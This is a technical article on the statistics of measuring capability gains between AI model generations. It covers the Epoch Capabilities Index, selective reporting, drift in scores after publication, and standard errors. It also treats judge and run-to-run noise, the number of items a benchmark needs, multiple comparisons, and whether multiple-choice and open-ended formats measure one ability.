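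The current list includes several closely related benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4. When a model has taken both the original and repaired versions of FrontierMath, Epoch AI uses only the repaired version's score, which avoids one kind of double counting. If an evaluator enters the two formats of a mixed benchmark separately, that benchmark counts about twice. Entering a single total avoids this but doesn't show which format improved.

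New benchmarks have a different problem, because nearly every model at first scores close to zero, on the flat part of the curve. A score of 1% is −4.6 logits, which fits a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty 23 index points above the model, but also one with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty 46 points above it. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

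Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty can inflate the measured gain between generations. The first model to score 30% on such a benchmark gets a capability estimate that is too high, and the estimate falls somewhat when more models score well and the fit lowers the difficulty. The strongest models are most affected because they have few other informative scores. Their scores near 100% on older benchmarks set a lower bound on their capability but barely limit how high it could be.

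### Selective reporting

A developer can publish scores only for the benchmarks on which its new model did well. The fit would treat the missing scores as tests nobody ran and overestimate the model's ability. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI guards against this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores.

This defence now covers most of the index's 59 benchmarks. Epoch runs 13 itself, 32 come from outside leaderboards and 14 rely on developers' own reports. Those 14 are mostly older tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, so selective reporting probably affects models from 2023 and early 2024 more than recent ones. If selective reporting inflated the older models' scores, it made the gain since then look smaller.

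Ho and colleagues looked for signs of favourable reporting or of training aimed at particular tests. They compared models' capabilities on benchmarks from 2024 onwards that at least one major developer had reported with their capabilities on those that none had. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about two months of progress at the faster pace. Chance could explain the difference, because gaps as large were common when they repeatedly divided the benchmarks into random groups (average p-value 0.22).

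This doesn't rule out a real effect of that size, because there were only about ten benchmarks in each group and one report from one developer was enough to classify a benchmark as reported. A bias that applied equally to every generation would mostly cancel out of a gain. A bias that changed over time would distort the gain, for example if a developer started training for a benchmark between A and B. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more, so a gain from a closed model to an open one is especially suspect.

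### Scores that move after publication

Epoch fits all the data jointly, so adding a model or a benchmark can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. The published index covered 39 benchmarks and 147 models in an early edition, 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Overview*, and 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the current list.

For example, the best setting of OpenAI's o3 scored 144.25 in Epoch AI's early edition, probably from late 2025, and 147.06 in the September 2026 data, although the model is the same.

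| Model | Early edition | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.69 | 126.19 | +0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.22 | 141.80 | +2.58 |
| o1 | 140.83 | 142.67 | +1.84 |
| o3 | 144.25 | 147.06 | +2.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.50 | 146.93 | +4.43 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.00 | 0 (anchor) |

The gains between generations also changed from one edition to the other. The gain from o3 to GPT-5 fell from 5.75 points in the early edition to 2.94 in the later one. At 14 points a year, that is a drop from about five months of progress to about two and a half. The gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 grew from 3.28 points to 5.13.

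New data explain only part of this. The early edition scored each reasoning setting separately, and the table shows the best of those scores. The later edition takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across all its settings, so the combined result can be higher than that of any single setting. The anchor also changed, since 150 was the score of GPT-5 at medium effort in the early edition.

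Both models' scores should therefore come from the same edition. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, ProPakistani reported its score as 161 and that of GPT-5.5 Pro as 160. By September the scores had risen to 162.48 and 161.71, a gap of 0.77 points. Subtracting GPT-5.5 Pro's June score from Fable 5's September score gives a gap of 2.5 points, about three times as large.

Anyone who publishes a gain from the index should give the date of the data and keep a copy of it. Freezing the older benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, as fixed-parameter calibration does for anchor items, would make old scores much more stable. It would also preserve early mistakes, including the overestimated difficulty of benchmarks that were new at the time.

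### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic uses its own version of the index to check whether AI is speeding up AI development. It reports the results in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes its tests of the model. The internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of the card. Anthropic started from Epoch's published code, according to *Epoch AI*, a companion page to that summary.

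Anthropic splits the trend at an earlier model, fits a line to each side and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The result depends heavily on the model chosen for the split.

| Split at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

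All three ratios indicate faster progress, but the largest comes from the latest split, which leaves the shortest period and the fewest models for the second line. Most of the benchmarks are also too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score, which pulls the later line upwards, is among the least certain. According to the summary, other reasonable choices of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker. Anthropic attributes the bend to advances by human researchers, not to AI speeding up its own development. The slope can't show whether this is right, because it measures only how fast capabilities rose.

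Anthropic's scores aren't comparable to Epoch's public ones, even though both use the same formula and Anthropic's data include Epoch's. Few models have been run on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak, and an error in that link would shift or stretch the scores that depend on the internal benchmarks. The internal benchmarks may also measure different skills. If Mythos Preview scored 165 on Anthropic's index and another company's model scored 162 on Epoch's, the 3-point difference would have no clear meaning.

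Ratios of slopes are somewhat easier to compare, because differences in the scales' zero points and units cancel out. Anthropic's 1.86 and Epoch's 1.95 are close, but Epoch's ratio describes a change in slope across the whole industry in April 2024, while Anthropic's describes one more than a year later, on mostly private tests.

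## How large the error on a measured gain is

Model B's rescored gain over model A is 13.8 points, but an evaluator who repeated the comparison with 100 other questions of the same kind, or ran both models again, would get a different number. The standard error measures how much the gain typically varies across such repetitions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Over many repetitions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gain.

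### Where the error comes from

| Source of error | What shrinks it | Do more items help? |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of items | More items; testing both models on the same items | Yes |
| Run-to-run variation in the models' answers | More runs; more items | Yes |
| A judge that treats the two models' answers differently | More judges; human marks on both models' answers | No |
| The link between two benchmark versions | More anchor items or common models | Only if the new items are anchors |
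| The fitted ability scale | More unrelated models in the calibration panel | Partly |

The first two errors average out as a benchmark grows, because each new item brings a new question and new answers. Adding items does little to reduce the other three, because the same judge grades every answer, the same link converts every score on the new version, and the same item parameters place every model on the scale.

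If the judge is equally harsh on A and B, the harshness cancels out of the gain. Most of the link error also cancels if both models took the new version. The gain is still affected by any bias the judge has towards one model's answers, and by the link error if A took the old version and B the new one.

Whether the choice of items counts as error depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy estimates performance across a broader population of similar questions. If the claim is only that B beats A on these 100 items, the interval needs to cover run-to-run variation and error from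 the judge. The claim most readers have in mind, that B is more capable, also requires the interval to cover error from the choice of items.

### The standard error of a score and of a gain

The basic formulas are in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a large population of possible items. If the scores on n independent items have variance Var(s), the standard error of the average is

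SE = √(Var(s) / n),

which for items marked right or wrong is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct. On the 60 multiple-choice items, A's 75% has a standard error of 5.6 points and B's 90% has one of 3.9.

If two models took different samples of items, the standard error of the gain is

SE(B − A) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²),

or 6.8 points here. When both models took the same items, the evaluator can do better by subtracting A's score from B's on each item and treating the differences d as the data:

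SE(B − A) = √(Var(d) / n).

The paired standard error is based on the difference between two models' scores on each item. Suppose that, on 60 multiple-choice items, model B alone is right on 12, model A alone is right on 3, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 45. B's score minus A's is +1 on 12 items, −1 on 3 and 0 on the rest, so the average difference is 9/60, or 15 percentage points. The average squared difference is 15/60 = 0.25, and subtracting 0.15² leaves a variance of 0.2275. Dividing by 60 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 6.2 points.

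That is larger than the error of either score, 5.6 or 3.9, because a gain contains the errors of both. They cancel only as far as the two models find the same items hard. In terms of the correlation ρ between their item scores,

SE(B − A) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B).

If the two scores are equally precise, the gain is less precise than either whenever ρ is below 0.5. In the example, ρ is only 0.19, so pairing helped little.

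*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares more than 100,000 pairs of models and finds that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. When a published table has no item-level data, a reader can therefore roughly check a gain by seeing whether it is at least twice √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is one model's accuracy and n is the number of questions. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so this check may not carry over to rubric scores.

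With only 15 disagreements, the normal approximation behind the 1.96 slightly understates the uncertainty. If neither model were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 3 would occur 3.5% of the time, not the 1.5% that the approximation gives.

### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume independent items. Reading tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests by translating one question many times. The clustered standard error of a paired gain first adds up, within each group c, how far the differences lie from the average difference d̄:

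SE = (1/n) × √( sum over groups c of [sum over items i in c of (d_i − d̄)]² ).

If the differences within a group rise and fall together, the inner sums are large, which makes the error large. If the differences are unrelated, the error is about the same as before.

Miller calculated both the simple and the clustered standard error of single scores for Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 1.34 points, about three times the simple error of 0.44. The clustered error was 1.9 times the simple one on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten versions each, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test. On the invented benchmark, suppose the 40 open-ended items were ten case studies with four questions each, and B's gains on questions about the same case correlated at 0.3. The variance would be 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large,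 and the standard error about 1.4 times as large.

### Running the models again

A language model can answer the same question differently from run to run, so the variance of an item score has two parts: variation in how hard the items are for the model, and variation between runs on the same item. Averaging K runs per item divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged. In Miller's illustration, where item success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, run-to-run variation makes up two thirds of the variance. Two runs per item then cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The evaluator must average the runs for each item before computing the standard error, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent observations.

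Pairing and averaging work especially well together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level if the evaluator uses neither technique. Using either one alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

On long tasks, run-to-run variation can move a score by several points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models in two harnesses, ten times per configuration, on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. Across twelve configurations, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then chose to "search" for a piece of code in one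 run and to "check" the source in the other. Only the run that checked the source solved the problem.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each model and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These counts cover only the variation between runs on the same 500 problems. A model that solves 35% of the problems in a single run has a total standard error of 2.1 points, and a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points accounts for about half the variance. Averaging ten runs would reduce the total standard error to about 1.6 points, mostly from the choice of problems.

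Setting the temperature (the control on randomness in a model's output) to zero is a poor substitute for repeated runs. It did not stop the scores from varying, and it lowered the average score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. Miller advises against it because turning every 60% chance of success into a certainty increases the variation between items, which more runs can't average out.

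A total score can also be stable when individual items are not. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration of a coding agent five times and got a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. About 60% of the variance came from whether the agent's work passed formal verification, so in this case the tested model added more noise than the judge.

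### The error budget of the example

If the item-by-item differences between B and A on the open-ended part have a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error with 40 items is 35/√40, or about 5.5 points. The judge correction, from 20 points to 12, is also uncertain, by an assumed 2 points. The multiple-choice part has 60% of the weight and the open-ended part 40%, so each part's error is multiplied by its weight before the squares are added.

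| Component | Standard error on its own part | After weighting | Squared | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice items | 6.2 | 3.7 | 13.7 | 71% |
| Open-ended items | 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 26% |
| Judge correction | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3% |
| Total | | 4.4 | 19.2 | |

The gain of 13.8 points therefore has a standard error of 4.4 and a 95% interval from about 5 to 22. B is very probably better than A on questions like these, but the data fit a modest improvement almost as well as a large one.

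Most of the error comes from having too few items. With four times as many of both kinds, the standard error would fall to 2.3, but adding more items could never bring it below the judge's contribution of 0.8. That contribution assumes an error of 2 points in the judge correction, which is optimistic for an evaluator who has no human marks to check against. If that error were 8 points, as large as the correction itself, the total standard error would rise from 4.4 to 5.4.

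Changing the benchmark version would add error from linking the two versions. In the simplest case, a shift estimated from m anchors has a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulty changes divided by √m. With 20 models on each side, that standard deviation was about 0.63 logits in the earlier example, so the standard error is 0.09 logits with 50 anchors and 0.28 with 5. Near the middle of the scale, these errors equal about 2 and 7 percentage points. Using five anchors would nearly double the total error, from 4.4 to 8.3 points, without counting the loss of pairing.

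School surveys routinely include this term. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, regularly reports both sampling and linking errors for its trends, as Robitzsch and Lüdtke note in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*. For 2018, analysts recomputed the countries' earlier averages on the new scale, compared them with the averages from the original scaling, and used a robust standard deviation of the differences as the link error, as OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) explains. A benchmark maintainer who refits an index could do the same with old models in place of countries.

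### More items, more runs or more judges

Generalizability theory is a method for deciding how to allocate the next batch of test calls. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to human and AI graders of an Advanced Placement language exam and contrasts it with classical test theory, which has a single error term. Generalizability theory splits the error into components for graders, items and occasions. A first study estimates these components, ideally from data in which every judge grades every system on every item several times. A decision study then puts the estimates into a formula to predict the error of untried designs.

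Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives the formula for comparing AI systems. The error variance of one system's average score, relative to the other systems, is

σ²_si / n_i + σ²_sj / n_j + σ²_sij / (n_i × n_j) + σ²_e / (n_i × n_j × n_r),

for n_i items, n_j judges and n_r repeated gradings. The term σ²_si is large when particular items suit particular systems, and σ²_sj when particular judges favour particular systems. The term σ²_sij covers combinations of all three, and σ²_e is what varies when a judge repeats a grading. The standard error of the gain between two systems is the square root of twice the total. A judge's overall severity doesn't appear, because it cancels out. The second term has no n_i in it, so adding items never reduces it.

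Suppose the variance of 35² = 1,225 per invented open-ended item consists of 500 from items that suit one model better, 500 from variation between the models' runs, and 225 from grading noise that differs each time an answer is graded. The first design below uses 40 gradings per model, and each alternative uses 160.

| Design | Standard error if the judge term is 2 points | Standard error if it is 8 points |
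|---|---|---|
| 40 items, 1 run, 1 judge | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| 160 items, 1 run, 1 judge | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| 40 items, 4 runs, 1 judge | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| 40 items, 1 run, 4 judges | 5.2 | 6.5 |

When the judge term is small, adding 120 new items is the best option, although someone has to write them. When it is large, adding three judges reduces the error most and requires no new answers from the models.

Anand's measurements suggest that the judge term is often large when judges score single answers against a general rubric. He collected 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt setups each) and calculated reliability, the share of variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. The conventional minimum is 0.8. On questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 open-ended prompts, a single current judge could not quite reach 0.8 even with infinitely many items,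 while five judges reached it with 30 items. When he added a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate to the panel, the number of judges needed rose from 5 to 25. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the judges used.

Switching to MT-Bench's own grading template, which has a 1–10 scale and reference answers for some categories, cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3 on matched material. Asking judges which of two answers was better almost removed the judge term. But a system's answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, so each pair needs to be judged in both orders.

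In any such study, stored responses can make judges look more consistent than they are. Anand's judges at first looked perfectly consistent because their calls went through a gateway that stored earlier responses, and 99.8% of the repeated gradings were identical copies. The components also depend on what the first study varied. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds prompt wording as a component and recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in real use.

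### How many items a given gain needs

Before building or choosing a benchmark, an evaluator can calculate how many items it takes to detect a gain of δ. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance of the true item-by-item differences, σ²_A and σ²_B are the run-to-run variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With one run each, the bracketed term is the variance of the differences, which in the example is 0.2275 for multiple-choice items and 0.35² for open-ended ones. Any judge error that adding items can't reduce, here 2 points, must first be subtracted from the permitted error.

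| Gain to detect | Multiple-choice items | Open-ended items, no judge error | Open-ended items, 2-point judge error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 715 | 385 | No number is enough |
| 10 points | 179 | 97 | 141 |
| 15 points | 80 | 43 | 50 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many items. Open-ended questions appear to need fewer items because partial credit makes the differences between models on each item smaller and more regular, but errors in the judge's grading limit how small a gain they can detect. To detect a gain below 2.8 × 2 = 5.6 points, the evaluator needs better grading.

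Guessing makes multiple-choice questions less sensitive to gains than the table indicates. With four options, a 10-point gain in knowledge raises the raw score by only 7.5 points, so detecting it takes about 318 items instead of 179.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest gain that an existing benchmark can reliably detect. For the invented benchmark as a whole, this is 2.8 × 4.4, or about 12 points, just below the measured gain. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest detectable gain is 13.2 points with one run per model and 7.5 with ten. He suggests at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gain takes 969.

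Published gains are often smaller than these limits. Anand found 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to a 0–5 scale. With 80 items and one judge, the smallest difference that his own data could distinguish from zero was 0.54 points, and none of the 17 reached it. That threshold comes from a wide mix of systems scored under a general rubric. It is probably too high for comparing a model with a slightly modified copy of itself, because a judge is likely to treat the two alike.

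### Forty changes between generations

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, compared observed score changes between model generations with what chance would produce. They tested three successive generations from each of four open-weight model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, which gave 40 generation-to-generation changes in score. Each benchmark had 200 fixed items and three prompt templates.

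The 40 changes in the published scores averaged 8.0 points in size, ignoring direction, compared with 2.2 points in a simulation where the generations did not differ. Of the 40 changes, 19 (47.5%) were declines. Counting declines as negative, the average gain was only about 2.3 points per generation. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

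The simulation treats the three prompts as independent tests, but they contain the same 200 questions. If the prompts gave identical results, the expected change from chance would be closer to 4 points, and the observed average would be about twice that instead of 3.6 times. Both models also answered the same questions, which reduces the noise. Fan and colleagues didn't keep the item-level answers, so nobody can calculate the paired errors, and they present the 3.6 as a descriptive ratio without claiming formal significance. The changes also aren't independent, because the middle generation of each line appears in two of them.

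Even so, the changes look too large for chance alone, so the models did behave differently on these tests. This doesn't show that half the new generations were less capable, because the benchmarks measure things like fairness and appropriate refusal, which a developer may trade off against other aims, and four of the five are non-standard versions. The models have at most 12 billion parameters, and Fan and colleagues limited answers to 64 tokens, even when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A newer model that reasons at greater length could reach that limit before giving its answer. None of the tests has rubric-graded answers, so the audit can't show how noisy a mixed-format gain would be.

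The standard error for one benchmark can't be used to infer anything about another. Yi gained 23 points on the safety test XSTest between its first and third generations but lost 5 on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping.

### Many comparisons and the best run

A release announcement may list 20 benchmarks. If the old and new models were equally good and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one test showed a significant gain at the usual 95% level. The evaluator can correct for this with Holm's method, which orders the p-values (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) uses this method to compare ways of combining benchmark scores, and reports every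 declared comparison, including null results.

Correcting for even two comparisons changes the result in the running example. The multiple-choice gain has a p-value of 0.035 by the coin-toss calculation, and the open-ended gain of 12 points, with its error of 5.9, has a p-value of 0.041. Each gain is significant at the 0.05 level when tested alone, but Holm's method requires the smaller p-value to be below 0.025, so neither is significant when the evaluator tests both. The overall gain has a p-value of about 0.002. The evidence supports the claim that B improved on the benchmark as a whole, but it is not strong enough to support a separate claim about either format.

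Reporting the best of several runs inflates a score, just as reporting the best of several settings does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes picking the best run after seeing the results as a subtler way of hiding the history behind a score. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a typical run-to-run deviation of 1.5 points. With that deviation, the best of five runs is on average 1.7 points above the true average, and the best of ten is 2.3 points above. If a developer ran the old model once and the new one ten times, then reported the new model's best run, it would appear to gain 2.3 points on average even if it were no better.

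The lenient rule from Humanity's First Exam, which counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, inflates scores far more. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench problems per attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

Readers often can't tell which of these they are looking at. Anand audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four of those that used a judge to compare systems stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

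## Whether one number can stand for the improvement

The 95% interval around B's overall gain runs from about 5 to 22 points, but a single overall gain makes sense only if both formats measure the same ability. Calculating a rate of progress from several such gains also requires equal steps on the scale to mean equal improvements. Adding items narrows the interval but doesn't make either assumption more likely to be true.

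### The same questions with and without options

The most direct way to compare the formats is to give the same models the same questions with and without answer options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) did this with questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Without the options, models wrote their own answers, and a second model checked each one against the official answer. Many multiple-choice questions are too vague without their options, so the study used only those that two annotators judged to be specific enough and to have a single correct answer, 126 from GPQA Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro.

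Scores on the GPQA questions fell by more than 20% across models, and the best model reached only 60%. Small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up in the rankings, while some open-weight models, including WizardLM 2, dropped markedly.

Removing the options from a multiple-choice question makes it harder, and an item response model can account for that with a higher difficulty. Lower scores alone therefore don't show that the two formats measure different abilities. But if models that score equally well with options drop by different amounts without them, a single ability can't explain both results.

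Two other comparisons found more stable rankings. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on 150 news questions in both formats. Accuracy was 86.9% with five options and 70.2% to 71.1% without options, depending on the grader, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. Correcting for guessing lowers the 86.9% only to 83.6%, so guessing explains about 3 points of the roughly 16-point gap. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found similar rankings for most models on filtered MMLU-Pro questions, with open-ended scores about 5% to 10% lower. The exceptions were the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, which did particularly well when writing their own answers.

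In both studies that found exceptions, the exceptions were whole families or types of model, which is a concern when comparing generations. If a developer trains B more heavily on written answers than it trained A, B can improve more on the open-ended part than on the multiple-choice part, even if the two formats rank most other models similarly.

### Answering without the question

Multiple-choice scores can also reflect how well a model spots the right option without knowing the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On items left out of its training, it scored 39% for MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% for MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. MMLU-Pro's builders used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, which may have made the right one easier to spot.

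This shows that the options contain clues, but not that models use them when they can read the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined whether models that reason before answering exploit such clues more. Reasoning improved accuracy in 27 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Longer reasoning barely helped with the options alone. Most of the multiple-choice gain from reasoning is therefore unlikely to come from better use of clues in the options.

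Some of the strategies were also legitimate. A model might pick "1.5" because it looks like a messy number, but models more often inferred the likely question from the options, which takes knowledge of the subject. This distinction matters in *BenchMarker*, where models scored much higher on items they could also answer from the options alone, but slightly lower on items that its shortcut detector flagged. An evaluator can test A and B on the options alone, but if B scores higher, that is a reason to read its answers before discounting its gain.

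A model's preference for particular answers can also affect its score. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its method places items close together when the same models tend to do unusually well or badly on them. Neighbouring items often shared a correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". Across four benchmarks, this pattern was stronger when the evaluator scored the option's letter than when it scored the text. The method estimates how much such preferences contribute to a model's score, so an evaluator could use it to check whether they explain part of a multiple-choice gain.

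### Items that favour one generation

An old and a new model of equal ability should have the same chance of answering an item correctly. If they don't, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF). New models do better on most items because they are more able, so a test for DIF has to compare models of equal ability.

The Mantel–Haenszel test groups models, usually by total score, and compares the two generations within each group. For example, it could compare 30 older and 30 newer models on an open-ended item marked right or wrong.

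| Band | Old, right | Old, wrong | New, right | New, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker 30 models | 8 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Stronger 30 models | 7 | 3 | 17 | 3 |

Ignoring the bands, 15 old models and 23 new ones got the item right, so the new models' odds of success were 3.3 times as high. The test combines the comparisons within bands into one odds ratio:

α = sum over bands of (new right × old wrong / band size) ÷ sum over bands of (new wrong × old right / band size).

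Here α = (72/30 + 51/30) / (32/30 + 21/30), or about 2.3, so the item is about 0.84 logits easier for new models than for old models of similar strength. With only 60 models, though, chance would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten. For an item with several rubric points, the evaluator can instead compare the average points of old and new models within each band.

Comparing generations this way requires old and new models of similar ability, so the panel needs small recent models and large older ones. If all the open-ended items favour new models, a total score that includes those items will hide part of the effect. To test a whole format, the evaluator should group models by multiple-choice score and compare the open-ended results of old and new models within each group. A difference would show that the gap between generations depends on the format, but not why. The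 new models may write better, the judge may favour their style, or the old models may have seen the multiple-choice questions in training.

Paquin and Jain come closest to testing old against new models on real data. They estimated the difficulty of MMLU's questions separately from 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, and 606 more recent ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.83, whereas estimation error alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.97. Most questions kept roughly the same difficulty, but enough changed to affect a link between the two generations. Paquin and Jain also compared model families and found moderate or large DIF in 30% of questions for Yi models and 45% for Solar models, relative to Llama models of similar ability.

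The language of a question can matter even more. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found significant DIF relative to English in 48.3% of the MGSM items it tested, even though they are translations of the same math problems. Difficulties shifted by an average of 1.14 logits. For MMLU, the figures were 31.8% and 1.50 logits. Neither benchmark has rubric-graded answers, and differences in grading could add to the DIF on benchmarks that do.

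When only a few items show differential item functioning (DIF), the evaluator can drop them from the set used to link the two generations' scales, or give them separate difficulties for each generation. When a whole format shows DIF, a single gain is an average of two different changes, one for each format.

### Reporting two gains or fitting two abilities

The simplest solution is to report a separate gain for each format. In the invented benchmark, after rescoring, B gained 15 points on the multiple-choice items and 12 on the open-ended ones. In logits, with the guessing correction, the gains are 1.18 and 0.49, so the choice of scale still affects the comparison, as it did before rescoring. The difference of 0.69 logits has a standard error of about 0.56, so we can't tell from these 100 items whether B really improved more on one format.

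An evaluator with results from a large panel of models can instead fit two correlated abilities for each model, θ_MC for multiple choice and θ_OE for open-ended answers. The model's score on each item depends only on its ability in that item's format. The evaluator assumes that the pairs of abilities follow a two-dimensional normal distribution and estimates their correlation ρ from the panel. A high ρ means that answers in one format make the estimate for the other more precise, while a ρ near zero leaves the two estimates almost independent.

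A high correlation ρ pulls a model's two estimates towards each other. If nearly all the older models were about equally good at both formats, the fit would underestimate how unbalanced a new model is. The evaluator should therefore also report the separate gains, which don't depend on the panel's correlation.

Paquin and Jain fitted a model of this kind to MMLU, with one ability for science and mathematics subjects and another for the rest. All the questions are multiple-choice, so the result concerns subject, not format. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, clearly below 1. The two-ability model predicted hidden answers better than a one-ability model, but the gain was tiny, at 244 units of log-likelihood over about 704,000 answers, or 0.0003 per answer.

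A small average difference between the two abilities can hide a large one for some models. The two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 83.5% of the panel. The models that did much better on science and mathematics were mainly those tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, with a gap of 0.88. If B were the first reasoning model in its line, a single ability could misestimate its gain even though it described most of the panel well.

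### How many abilities the scores contain

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further abilities in the data behind Epoch's Capabilities Index. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the next such sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability.

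The second component gave high scores to models that did well on tasks such as operating a computer and poorly on video understanding and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, and the lowest was GPT-5, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant. The analysis also filled in missing scores using the scores of similar models, which may make the data look more regular than they are.

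Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability raises performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents doesn't seem to have made its models equally strong at advanced mathematics. In a contingent world, a gain on an index is weaker evidence of improvement on tasks the index doesn't include.

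Scores may also rise together because a model's size can raise several distinct capabilities at once, making them look like one ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the dominant factor in standard statistical models of ability seemed to stand in for model size. He then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities, plus measurement error, determine the scores. It fitted the data better than standard factor models once he accounted for complexity. It also predicted scores on held-out tasks better than methods based on scaling laws, which relate performance to model size.

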